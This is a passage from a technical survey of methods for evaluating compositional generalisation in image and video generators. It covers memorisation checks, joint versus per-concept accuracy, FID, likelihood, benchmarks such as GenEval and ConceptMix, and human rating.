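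The test can miss copies when the training set contains near-duplicates. If an output is at distance 2 from one training image and 2.1 from another, the ratio of the distances is about 0.95, so the output passes as new even though it closely matches both images.

The U-Net's results show why accuracy and memorisation need to be considered together. Validation loss here is the denoising error on images not used in training.

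| Training images | Counting accuracy | Memorisation rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | almost perfect | near 100% | rises |
| 10,000 | peaks, then falls | lower | rises |
| 50,000 | peaks, then falls | lower still | rises |
| 100,000 | high and stable | near zero | doesn't rise |

Accuracy is high at both ends of the table because the model can copy the smallest training sets and learn to count from the largest. It is lower in between, where the model can do neither. The diffusion transformer did somewhat better, in that its accuracy peaked early with 10,000 images but not with 50,000.

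Validation loss is more useful than training loss here because it gives some warning of overfitting. But it rises both for the models that count almost perfectly and for those that lose the ability to count, so it doesn't predict how overfitting will affect the counts.

Copying is mainly a problem when testing classes that appear in the training data. If the experimenter withholds every image of small blue circles, the model cannot correctly answer a request for one by copying a training image. High accuracy on a withheld class is therefore much stronger evidence of generalisation than high accuracy on a class seen in training.

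### The product rule

Joint accuracy on a withheld class has a different weakness. It can stay low while a model makes real progress. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using shape, colour and size, each with two values. Like Park and colleagues' three-concept design, their basic training set contains a base class and the three classes that differ from it in one concept. The other four classes are new combinations.

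Okawa and colleagues define the distance between two classes as the number of concepts in which they differ. Three of the new classes are at distance 1 from the nearest trained class, and the last is at distance 2. The models learned the trained classes first, then the new classes at distance 1, then the one at distance 2. Performance on new combinations rose suddenly, which Okawa and colleagues attribute partly to its dependence on the product of the models' performance on each concept.

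If a model gets each concept right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets three concepts right with probability p³:

0.5³ = 0.125, and 0.9³ = 0.729

Guessing between two values gives 50% accuracy on each concept, so a joint accuracy of 12.5% shows no ability. The table adds a case with ten concepts for comparison.

| Accuracy on each concept | Three concepts, all correct | Ten concepts, all correct |
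|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

With three concepts, a 10-point gain in accuracy on each one raises joint accuracy by 9 points when it starts from 50% and by 27 points when it starts from 90%, so later improvements look much larger than earlier ones.

Three concepts aren't enough to turn slow learning into a jump. If accuracy on every concept rises steadily from 50% to 100%, joint accuracy on three concepts takes 69% of that period to climb from 20% to 80%. With ten concepts, it takes only 25%. So if joint accuracy on three concepts jumps, accuracy on at least one of them has probably risen quickly as well. Okawa and colleagues claim to explain the jump only partly, which seems right.

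Multiplying accuracies also assumes that errors are independent. If a model is 90% accurate on each of three concepts, its joint accuracy can range from 70%, if no image contains more than one error, to 90%, if the same images contain all the errors. Errors often occur together. In VGL, positions outside the trained range also led to errors in shape and size, so multiplying accuracies measured at positions within that range would have greatly overestimated joint accuracy.

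The evidence is also partly circular. Okawa and colleagues define accuracy on a class as the product of three probe probabilities, one per concept, so part of the multiplicative pattern follows from the definition. The score also depends on whether the probabilities are multiplied before or after averaging over images. If half the images are entirely right and half entirely wrong, multiplying within each image and then averaging gives 50%, while multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. The share of images in which every concept is correct avoids this ambiguity.

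### Do strict measures make gradual learning look sudden?

Researchers have had a similar argument about language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as capabilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly once model size or computing power passes a threshold. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of measure. They claimed, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that nonlinear or discontinuous measures produce apparent jumps, while linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable change.

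The product rule is one way this can happen. If a model gets credit only when all ten digits of its answer are right, its score follows the last column of the table above and stays near zero until accuracy on each digit is quite high.

Some of the original evidence for emergent abilities fits this argument. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) found that on several classification tasks the loss kept improving with more computing power while the error rate stayed close to random. But the loss fell for incorrect answers as well as correct ones, so the models weren't necessarily getting better at choosing between them. On the generative tasks, the loss curve bent at the point where the error rate started to fall.

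A smoother measure can also hide a real difference. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced exact accuracy with token edit distance, which gives credit for answers that nearly match the correct string. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that this rewards surface similarity over correct reasoning. For example, if the correct sum is 4,981, an answer of 4,281 has only one wrong digit but is off by 700.

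Other researchers have found jumps that remain under a different measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored saved checkpoints on multiple-choice exam questions by the probability each checkpoint assigned to the correct answer, and by the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both measures, like accuracy, improved sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

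*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) instead scored each answer by the largest loss on any single token. This measure is continuous, but one bad token is enough to give a bad score. On addition problems longer than those in training, models that differed only in their random seed still fell into separate clusters, so the strictness of exact matching couldn't fully explain the gap between successful and failed runs. A similar measure would help with images, where the error on the worst object may be more informative than the average error over all pixels.

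The debate is a reason to measure the colour of the small blue circles directly. Park and colleagues' probe returns a continuous probability, but a confident probe gives values near 0 or 1, so it behaves much like a strict cutoff. The average colour of each circle's pixels would be a better measure, because it would show whether individual circles change gradually from red to blue during training or switch abruptly.

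### Is the turn really invisible in loss and accuracy?

Park and colleagues support their claim with plots of the loss, the accuracy and the path through concept space for one training run. The loss plot covers only the three trained classes, so it was unlikely to show when the model learned to draw the fourth.

They could have measured the denoising loss on small blue circles, since their program can draw as many as they need. Averaging the loss over only the circle's pixels, at high noise levels, would make a change in the predicted colour easier to detect. Until someone plots that curve, the evidence supports only the claim that the loss on trained classes doesn't reveal the turn.

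The accuracy plot includes the withheld class but has one curve for the whole class, whereas the path uses separate average probe probabilities for colour and size. The illustrative figures in the earlier trajectories section show how much this difference matters. The last column multiplies the two averages, which assumes that colour and size errors are independent.

| Step (illustrative) | Blue | Small | Both |
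|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 3,000 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 6,000 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The last column dips and then recovers, so joint accuracy does show some sign of the detour in this example. It can't show the reason, though. Between steps 1,000 and 3,000, the model gets much better at size but worse overall because it has almost stopped drawing blue.

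The "blue" column shows this clearly, and anyone could plot it against training time as an ordinary curve, as Park and colleagues do for each concept in their three-concept experiment. Most of what the path reveals therefore comes from splitting accuracy by concept. Plotting colour against size adds no measurements, but it makes it easier to see which trained class the outputs are approaching. However, it hides the speed of learning unless the plot marks the training steps.

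The claim that the model can already draw small blue circles at the turn depends on the interventions, because neither kind of plot shows this by itself.

The path can also hide something that joint accuracy would catch. Consider two batches of images, both generated in response to a request for small blue circles:

- Half are large blue circles and half are small red ones. None is correct.
- Half are small blue circles and half are large red ones. Half are correct.

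Both batches are 50% blue and 50% small, so they occupy the same point in concept space. The simplest remedy is to report the share of outputs in each of the four classes, which lets readers work out the accuracy for colour, for size and for both. With many concepts, the classes are too numerous to list, but researchers can still report joint accuracy alongside the accuracy for each concept.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

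Papers on image generation often report Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares a set of generated images with a set of reference images as follows:

1. Pass both sets through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and record 2,048 features of each image.
2. Calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each set.
3. Compute the distance between the two, using r for reference and g for generated:

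FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The first term compares the means, and the second compares the covariances, which describe how the features vary individually and together. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and identical means and covariances give a score of 0.

FID needs no concept labels, and it can detect blurry images or a lack of variety. Its usefulness for testing generalisation depends heavily on the reference set. For example, suppose FID used only two features instead of Inception's, one for colour (1 for blue, 0 for red) and one for size (1 for small, 0 for large). Suppose also that two models get all three trained classes right and differ only on requests for small blue circles, and that each model generates the same number of images for each of the four possible requests.

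| Response to "small blue" | Distance from the three trained classes | Distance from all four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Small red circles | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Small blue circles | 0.09 | 0 |

If the reference images come from the training set, the model that fails to generate small blue circles gets the better distribution score. Small blue circles were withheld from that set, so generating them makes a model's outputs less like the reference images. When small blue circles are added to the reference set, the model that generates them scores better.

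The usual calculation of Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) doesn't take into account what the user asked for. A model that drew a small blue circle when asked for a large red one, and a large red circle when asked for a small blue one, could score a perfect 0, because the images as a whole would have the right distribution. Computing FID separately for each request would reveal the error, but estimating the covariance well takes thousands of images per request.

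Sethi and colleagues object that distribution scores like FID don't show which visual skills a model is weak in or how it fails. FID also compares images using features from a network trained to classify photographs, and these may differ only slightly between a scene with nine identical spheres and one with ten. The miscounted images in MOSAIC stayed sharp and varied, so FID might have changed little as counting got worse, but Jeong and colleagues don't report FID scores.

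### Likelihood on unseen images

Some generative models can also estimate how probable an image is. An experimenter could draw small blue circles, calculate their likelihood under the model, and take a high value as evidence that the model has learned the withheld class.

Relying on likelihood is risky because a model can give high likelihoods to images unlike those it generates. For *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then calculated likelihoods for photographs of house numbers. The models gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to photographs of the kind they had trained on, yet they didn't generate house numbers.

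Simple images tend to get high likelihoods because their pixels are easy to predict. Images of house numbers vary less from pixel to pixel than CIFAR-10 photographs do. A small blue circle on a plain background is simpler still, so it could score well under a model that has never learned to combine small with blue. These experiments did not use diffusion models, for which the effect could be larger or smaller, but the same caution seems sensible.

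A comparison between two conditions would be more informative. Take an image of a small blue circle and calculate

log p(image | small, blue) − log p(image | small, red)

The image is the same in both terms, so its simplicity largely cancels out. A positive difference means that asking for blue makes the blue circle more probable, as it should if the model has learned to combine the concepts. But the model still might not draw a small blue circle, because the image could be very improbable under both conditions.

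### The measures compared

The table assumes that the experimenter has withheld a known class or combination.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | only the training run | failure to fit the training data overall | small errors in count or colour; results on withheld conditions |
| Validation loss on trained conditions | images kept out of training | overfitting | which concepts overfitting harms |
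| Denoising loss on the withheld class | correct images of that class | poor noise estimates for the new condition | mistakes that build up during generation |
| Joint accuracy | a probe or rule for every requested concept | how often the whole request succeeds | which concept failed; copying, on trained conditions |
| Accuracy by concept | a probe or rule for each concept | which concept fails, and when | whether the same image gets every concept right |
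| Path through concept space | the same readings at many checkpoints | which trained class the outputs approach or leave | whether the same image gets every concept right; unmeasured concepts |
| Memorisation rate | the training images | close copies | wrong concept values; some copies of near-duplicates |
| FID | thousands of outputs and a suitable reference set | overall differences in image features | which concept failed; whether outputs match their requests |
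| Likelihood | a model that can estimate it, and correct images | how probable the model finds those images | whether the model would generate them |

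## Testing pretrained models with prompt benchmarks and human judges

Most people who test an image generator didn't train it and can't see its training data. They can find out how often it follows a prompt and which concepts it gets wrong, but not whether a request was new to the model. A correct image may therefore only be a variant of images that appeared many times in the training data.

### GenEval's prompts and scorer

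Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, built one of the most widely used tests of prompt-following. Its 553 prompts fill short templates with random choices from 80 everyday objects, 11 colours, the numbers two to four and four relative positions. "A photo of a blue cow" is typical. The scorer works as follows:

1. An object detector trained on photographs finds the objects in the image and outlines them.
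2. For a counting prompt, the scorer compares the number of detected objects with the request. The detector tends to report too many objects when several are alike, so for this task it has to be 90% confident instead of the usual 30%.
3. For a position prompt, the scorer compares the centres of the two objects, which must be a minimum distance apart.
4. For a colour prompt, the scorer crops the image to the object and paints the background grey. CLIP then chooses the colour that fits best.

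An image passes only if everything in the prompt is right. The overall score is the average over six tasks.

To check the scorer, Ghosh and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,200 images. The scorer agreed with the raters 83% of the time, and pairs of raters agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five raters agreed, the scorer matched them 91% of the time.

### How far recall alone can get

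Ghosh and colleagues also scored a baseline that retrieves existing images instead of generating new ones. For each prompt, they used CLIP to find the best match in LAION-5B, a collection of about 5 billion captioned web images. This baseline can therefore pass a prompt only when a suitable image is already in the collection.

| Task | Retrieved images | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | IF-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
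| One object | 89% | 97% | 97% |
| Two objects | 22% | 38% | 74% |
| Counting | 37% | 35% | 66% |
| Colour | 62% | 76% | 81% |
| Relative position | 3% | 4% | 13% |
| Two objects, each with its own colour | 0% | 6% | 35% |
| Average | 35% | 43% | 61% |

Scoring 97% on single objects is hardly any evidence of generalisation when a search engine scores 89%. The search engine also beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 on counting. IF-XL's 35% on the last task is more interesting, because the search engine never succeeded there.

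LAION-5B may still contain suitable images for the last task. CLIP often confuses which colour belongs to which object, so it may have missed them. The baseline is therefore a minimum for what recall could achieve, and nobody knows how far above it the true figure is.

Benchmark designers can make recall less likely by choosing strange prompts. *ImagineBench*, one of the tests used in *DraCo* (2025), targets unusual combinations of objects and attributes. But something rare in the world can be common on the web, where people post pictures of things because they are odd.

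### Longer prompts, scored by questions

T2I-CompBench, another benchmark from 2023, also relies on templates, though ChatGPT wrote some of its prompts. Each prompt contains at most five concepts. The benchmark uses an object detector called UniDet to assess counting. *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that T2I-CompBench scores were often too close to tell models apart, and introduced a test with longer prompts.

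ConceptMix starts with an object and adds k further concepts from eight categories: objects, colours, numbers, shapes, sizes, textures, styles and spatial relations. The language model GPT-4o turns the list into a natural description and rejects impossible combinations. It would reject a triangle-shaped person but accept a horse made of glass. After the image generator draws the scene, GPT-4o answers one yes-or-no question about the image for each concept. The image gets full marks only if all k + 1 answers are yes.

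Wu and colleagues tested eight models with 300 prompts at each level from k = 1 to k = 7. Every model got worse as k rose. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored close to zero by k = 3. DALL·E 3 did best, but with one added concept it scored 75% on numbers and 61% on spatial relations, compared with 100% on colours and styles.

Wu and colleagues argue that no model could pass by memorising its training set, because the concepts can form about 145 billion combinations. This is a good argument against exact recall of the longest prompts, since most of those full combinations are probably new. It is weaker for short prompts, which account for most of the successes. Even a prompt with seven added concepts can consist of pairs that the model has seen thousands of times. In the controlled experiments, accuracy depended heavily on how many pairs appeared in training, which ConceptMix can't measure.

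### Is the scorer getting worse, or are the models getting better?

Automatic scorers can become misleading as image generators change. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked GenEval against 23,226 human judgements on images from eight models. Three people looked at each image, and the majority decided whether it matched the prompt. The last column of the table is a calculation explained below.

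| Model | Human score | GenEval's score | Expected from a scorer that is right 83% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 45% |
| SDXL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 68% |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 75% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 78% |

GenEval scores Gemini 17.7 points too low and ranks it below Bagel, although human judges rated Gemini higher. This error is much larger than the gains of two or three points that papers often present as progress. With longer, rewritten prompts, the human scores of Bagel, Qwen-Image, Gemini and Flux.1-dev were all between 94.8% and 96.7%, which leaves GenEval little room to measure further improvement.

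Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. They argue that images from newer models look different from those the scorer was built for, so it judges them less accurately. That may be part of the explanation, but a scorer that never gets any worse would produce much the same pattern. Suppose it is always right 83% of the time, which was its agreement with people in 2023. By the formula for a probe's errors given earlier, a model with a true score of p would then get

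0.83 · p + 0.17 · (1 − p)

This gives the last column of the table, which is within four points of GenEval's score for every model. For a weak model, the scorer's mistakes roughly cancel out, because it wrongly passes some of the many bad images and wrongly fails some of the good ones. A strong model makes few bad images, so almost all the mistakes lower its score. The calculation assumes that the scorer is equally accurate on good and bad images, and the 83% came from a different set of raters, so the close fit may be partly luck. Still, the growing gap doesn't by itself show that the scorer has become less accurate. Comparing its agreement with people image by image, for old and new models, would show whether it has.

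The same caution applies to an audit in *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way to control image generation more closely. GenEval's scorer failed 227 of EPIC's images, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (84%) correct. But if 95% of a model's images are correct and the scorer judges 83% of images accurately, about 80% of the images it fails will be correct. The auditor was also a model, and because it checked only the failures, the audit can't show how many incorrect images passed.

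The evidence of drift is stronger for scorers that answer questions about images. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. Kamath and colleagues ran it with three versions of Qwen's vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. They measured how often a correct image scored higher than an incorrect one, which doesn't depend directly on how many images are correct. Each version did well on images from generators older than itself and worse on images from newer ones. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes that any judge would find harder to spot, but that wouldn't easily explain why the drop in performance is linked to each judge's release date.

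### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues replaced GenEval's prompts with 800 harder ones, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Each contains three to ten "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, counts or relations. They kept the templates because free-form prompts can be impossible to check. One T2I-CompBench prompt describes the flavours of an aged wine, and it isn't clear what a correct picture would show.

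Human raters ticked off the atoms that each image got right.

| Model | Atoms correct | Whole prompts correct | Whole prompts correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 67.8% | 14.3% | 19.0% |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0% | 15.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 26.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 31.0% | 32.3% |

These figures date from December 2025 and may not show what the best current models can do. OpenAI has since released GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-2.5, both listed in *GenOlympiad* (2026), a newer benchmark for frontier image models.

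A model can score low on whole prompts without having special trouble combining things. After rewriting, Qwen-Image got 85.3% of atoms right. If its errors were independent, it would get 0.853³, or 62%, of three-atom prompts entirely right and 0.853¹⁰, or 20%, of ten-atom prompts. Averaged over all eight lengths, the predicted score is about 38%, close to the actual 35.8%. Most of the gap between 85.3% and 35.8% therefore comes from requiring every atom to be correct.

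In rewriting, GPT-4o adds detail to the prompt before it goes to the image generator. This almost doubled Flux's score without changing its weights. As with overprompting on the circle models, a different input brought out an ability that the original wording had not. A score with rewriting also measures the two models together, and GPT-4o may have done some of the combining by describing the scene more explicitly.

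Kamath and colleagues also propose a new automatic scorer, Soft-TIFA. For each atom in a prompt, a vision-language model is given one question, and Soft-TIFA records the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The prompt's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. Soft-TIFA scores a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, and it seems to drift less.

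The scores themselves are too generous, however. Soft-TIFA gives Gemini 44.6% on whole prompts, where people give it 31.0%. Suppose an image has four atoms, three of which are clearly right, with probabilities of 0.99, and one of which is clearly wrong, with a probability of 0.01. The geometric mean is

(0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01)^¼ ≈ 0.31

A person would give this image 0. Soft-TIFA is useful for ranking images, but its average isn't an estimate of how many prompts a model gets right.

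### Eight pretrained models asked for red circles

Sethi and colleagues also tested eight pretrained text-to-image models on the skills from their controlled experiments. They prompted the models for red circles on a white background, or for an arrow when testing rotation.

| Skill | Requests | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 to 10 circles | exact number |
| Position | nine cells of a grid | correct cell |
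| Size | six diameters, from 10% to 90% of the image's width | within 25% of the requested diameter |
| Rotation | eight compass directions | within 22.5 degrees |

Sethi and colleagues used fixed rules to find the red pixels and measure the objects. When scoring, they excluded the roughly 2% of images that contained no red object the rules could measure.

A model can pass some of these tests while ignoring the request. One that always puts the circle in the middle gets one position in nine right, or 11.1%, and three of the eight models scored exactly that. To measure what a model could score by luck, Sethi and colleagues randomly reassigned the requests among the images and scored them again. They set the chance level at the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, so a model that ignores the prompt should exceed it only about one time in 20. With 32 pairs of models and skills, one or two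 could still exceed it by luck, so a score just above the chance level is weak evidence that a model has the skill.

| Model | Position | Rotation | Count | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein | 89.4% | 74.4% | 58.0% | 16.7% |
| Shuttle 3 | 61.2% | 31.7% | 49.2% | 16.7% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 32.2% | 35.6% | 41.0% | 20.0% |
| PixArt-α | 11.1% | 13.8% | 32.0% | 31.7% |

FLUX.2 klein was the best of the eight models on count, position and rotation. No model scored above chance on size, not even PixArt-α, which scored highest. If the six diameters are evenly spaced, a circle half as wide as the image counts as correct for two of them, 42% and 58% of the image's width. A model that always drew that circle could score 33% on size.

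Sethi and colleagues fitted a line relating the diameter of each drawn circle to the diameter requested. A model that drew circles at the requested size would have a slope of 1, but the slopes ranged from 0.013 to 0.076. Even at 0.076, raising the requested diameter from 10% to 90% of the image's width widens the circle by only about 6% of the image's width.

The models may still be able to draw circles of different sizes. Captions rarely give an object's width as a share of the picture, so the models may not have learned what such descriptions mean. Someone could check this by asking for "a tiny red dot" or by intervening on the models' internal representations.

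The pretrained results are best used to compare the eight models with each other. Sethi and colleagues warn against comparing them with the results from their own models, because the requests and tolerances differ and the pretrained models never trained on these simple drawings. For example, the 58% on count covers all the numbers from one to ten, most of which are surely common in web images. The 52.5% that Sethi and colleagues' own models averaged on counts outside their trained range covers four numbers that were definitely excluded from the training set. The tolerances for size and angle are also about five times looser than in the controlled tests.

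### Counting concepts in the captions

Researchers can recover some of the missing information when a model's training captions are public. Jeong and colleagues searched LAION-2B, which many diffusion models train on, for captions containing number words. They took a random 5% of these and had a language model keep phrases that count physical things, such as "two dogs", and discard dates, prices and measurements. They then asked Stable Diffusion 3 for different numbers of objects, with 830 prompts for each number. The model was more accurate for numbers that appeared more often in the captions.

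Small numbers are more common and easier to draw, so this correlation doesn't show that frequency is the cause. Jeong and colleagues used MOSAIC to test the effect of frequency directly. One training set of 100,000 images had 22,550 scenes with one sphere and 3,000 with ten, an imbalance modelled on LAION-2B. Another had equal numbers of each. Models learned to count reliably from either kind of set when it had enough images, but struggled when it had fewer. Jeong and colleagues conclude that scene complexity mattered more than the imbalance.

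However, MOSAIC provides little evidence about larger imbalances, because its most common count is only 7.5 times as frequent as its rarest. In LAION-2B's captions, "in front of" appears over ten times as often as "left of", and obscure concepts could be thousands of times rarer than common ones.

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o label 1,000 captions from LAION-5B, of which 882 mentioned an object. Among these, 476 mentioned a colour, 269 a style, 24 a shape and 20 a spatial relation. Models did best on colour and style, the two most common of these attributes, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a model's skill with a concept depends on how often the concept appears in training. But colour was also easy and direction hard in MOSAIC, where Jeong and colleagues gave every value the same number of images, so some concepts are probably just easier to learn.

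The average caption covered 2.75 of the eight categories, and none covered more than six. Wu and colleagues suggest this is a likely reason why models fail on longer prompts. But a sample of 1,000 captions is too small to show that any particular request is new. A combination that appears in none of them could still have a true rate as high as 0.3%, or 15 million captions in a collection of 5 billion. Captions also leave things out, so a picture of three dogs isn't counted as an example of three dogs if its caption only names the park.

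### Withholding combinations from a model that already exists

Fine-tuning gives researchers control over at least the last part of a model's training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) rendered four shapes in eight colours, fine-tuned three pretrained models on some of the 32 combinations, and tested whether the models could recognise, rather than draw, objects with other combinations.

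Two of the models, CLIP and ViLT, match images with text. The third, Diffusion Classifier, uses Stable Diffusion to classify images. It adds noise to an image, has the network estimate that noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest error. The table shows accuracy on images of a single object, where the models chose among all 32 labels.

| Model | Withheld combinations, before fine-tuning | Withheld combinations, after | Trained combinations, after |
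|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.4% | 91.2% | 95.6% |
| ViLT | 44.9% | 77.2% | 94.7% |
| Diffusion Classifier | 60.0% | 99.5% | 97.2% |

Diffusion Classifier did best on the withheld combinations, but the first column makes that result hard to interpret. All three models score well above the roughly 3% expected from guessing in that column, so they could already recognise many of these combinations before Pearson and colleagues fine-tuned them. The combinations were withheld only from the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning may have taught the models how cubes and cones look in this style of drawing, which would help them use what they had already learned about red cubes.

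The models' ranking changed when each image contained two objects. ViLT got 99.3% of the withheld combinations right, CLIP 80.2% and Diffusion Classifier 72.8%. In this test, the models chose among only three labels, all from the withheld set, so they couldn't wrongly choose a familiar combination, which is the mistake one would most expect from a model that hasn't learned to combine concepts.

Pearson and colleagues also ran harder tests that offered familiar labels and labels with the attributes or relations swapped. All three models struggled to tell "left" from "right" in these tests, and direction was also difficult in MOSAIC. It would be risky to infer what Stable Diffusion can draw from any of these scores, because picking the right label from a list is a different task from producing the image.

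### What raters are asked

Human evaluation can measure different things, depending on the question judges are asked. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, a 2023 survey of 37 papers, found that 20 included human evaluation. Of these, 18 asked about overall quality and 14 about relevance to the prompt. Many used fewer than 100 images per model. With 100 images and a true success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points, so 100 images are too few to detect most of the improvements that papers report.

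Preference is the vaguest measure. On LMArena, a public website, users see two images made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), Qwen-Image-2.0 had a rating of 1168 in April 2026 and ranked ninth. These ratings are useful to someone choosing an image generator, but users can vote for an image because it is beautiful, even if it shows the wrong number of dogs.

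Sometimes researchers mix the criteria deliberately. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tells raters to go by personal preference and, if unsure, to consider quality, consistency with the text and aesthetics, so it's impossible to tell afterwards which of these decided a vote. *Alchemist* (2025) has three raters compare each pair of images on relevance, aesthetics, complexity and defects separately. *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) asks which image is more realistic "regardless of the text", to separate how an image looks from how well it matches the text.

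Prompt-following is the most relevant of these for testing generalisation. Kamath and colleagues asked raters "Does the image align with the prompt?" and added a second question about quality, mainly so that they wouldn't mark down an ugly but correct image. All three raters agreed on 85.1% of images. When three yes-or-no answers aren't unanimous, one of the three pairs still matches, so this is equivalent to pairs agreeing about 90% of the time. The corresponding figures are 88% in GenEval and 85% in ConceptMix. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) asked raters to score how well an image or video matches its description from 1 to 5. Agreement was 0.72 for images and 0.70 for videos on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

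High agreement means less when almost every image is correct. If raters say yes to 97% of images, they will agree most of the time even if they don't look carefully. After Ghosh and colleagues corrected for chance, the scorer's agreement with people on GenEval's single-object task was close to zero because there were hardly any failures.

### What people catch and what they miss

People can correctly judge many images that confuse a detector. GenEval's position rule would probably mark a correct picture of a suitcase under a table as wrong, because the two objects overlap a lot. GenEval also has trouble with the colour of objects with holes, with several overlapping objects of the same kind, and with clip art, which looks unlike its detector's training photographs. It can count people but not their fingers, whereas a rater would notice an extra finger immediately. A rater could also recognise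 the touching triangles that the shape rule rejected in Sethi and colleagues' controlled experiments.

Raters get less reliable as prompts get longer. Wu and colleagues asked five people to judge each image as a whole and then to answer a question about each concept. In 4.5% of cases, a rater said the image matched the prompt but then answered no for at least one concept. In another 4.9%, the rater said it didn't match but then found every concept correct. When prompts had seven added concepts, human raters gave DALL·E 3 much higher scores than GPT-4o gave it, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the human raters overlooked details. Checking one concept at a time, as the raters did for GenEval 2, is a sensible remedy.

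Raters cannot tell from an image alone whether it is out-of-distribution, because a small blue circle looks the same whether the model trained on thousands of them or none. Raters can say whether a blue cow is unusual in their own experience, but the model may have trained on many blue cows. If researchers have the training set, they can show raters the closest training images and ask whether the output is a copy. This only checks for copies of individual images, so someone would still have to search the training data for the combination of attributes.

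### Could trajectories replace some human evaluation?

Park and colleagues suggest that monitoring a model's path through concept space could replace part of human evaluation. It clearly can for simple concepts. Suppose a team saves 40 checkpoints and generates 160 images for each of four classes at each checkpoint, or 25,600 images in total. With three raters per image, people would have to make 76,800 judgements, more than three times as many as in the audit of GenEval. A probe can make these judgements in minutes.

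The team would still need people to check the probe against hand-labelled images. When the team is measuring a path, these images should come from before, during and after the turn. If the probe's errors change at about the same time as the model's outputs, those errors could distort the path or even make a turn appear where there is none.

The savings would be smaller for a realistic image generator. A path can't show whether people like the picture or whether anything outside the measured concepts looks wrong, so evaluators would still have to ask. Outside researchers also rarely have the checkpoints they would need to follow a path.

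Monitoring also doesn't solve the problem of hidden training data. If a commercial model's path turned towards small blue circles, the model might just have seen enough of them by that point in training.

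## Applying the tests to video and language models

The ground-truth concepts in a video include properties visible in a single frame, such as a circle's colour and size, and properties of the change between frames, such as its velocity. A physical law determines which later frames are correct. In text, a concept can be a word in a command or an operation to carry out on a string, and a grammar or program determines the correct output. As with images, the experimenter withholds some values or combinations from training and then asks the model for them.

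### Balls with known velocities

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked whether a diffusion model can learn laws of motion from videos alone. They used a physics simulator to make three kinds of simple scene: a ball moving sideways at constant velocity, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling under gravity while moving sideways.

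They describe a video with two equations:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + δ · F(zₜ) and Iₜ = R(zₜ)

Here z lists the concept values, such as position and velocity, and δ is the time between frames. F is the physical law that determines how the values change, and R draws the frame I. The image experiments needed only the equivalent of R.

The model receives the first three frames of a 32-frame video, which are enough to work out the velocity, and generates the rest. Kang and colleagues then measure the result as follows:

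1. Find each ball's centre by averaging the positions of all pixels of its colour.
2. Discard frames in which part of a ball is out of view and, for collisions, frames before the impact.
3. Calculate the velocity from the change in the centre between frames.
4. Average the absolute difference from the simulator's velocity over all the remaining frames and balls.

If the correct velocity is 2.0 and the generated ball moves at 2.0, 2.5, 2.5 and 3.0, the error is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.5. The same measurement on the simulator's own videos of constant motion gives an error of 0.010, so no model could be expected to do better.

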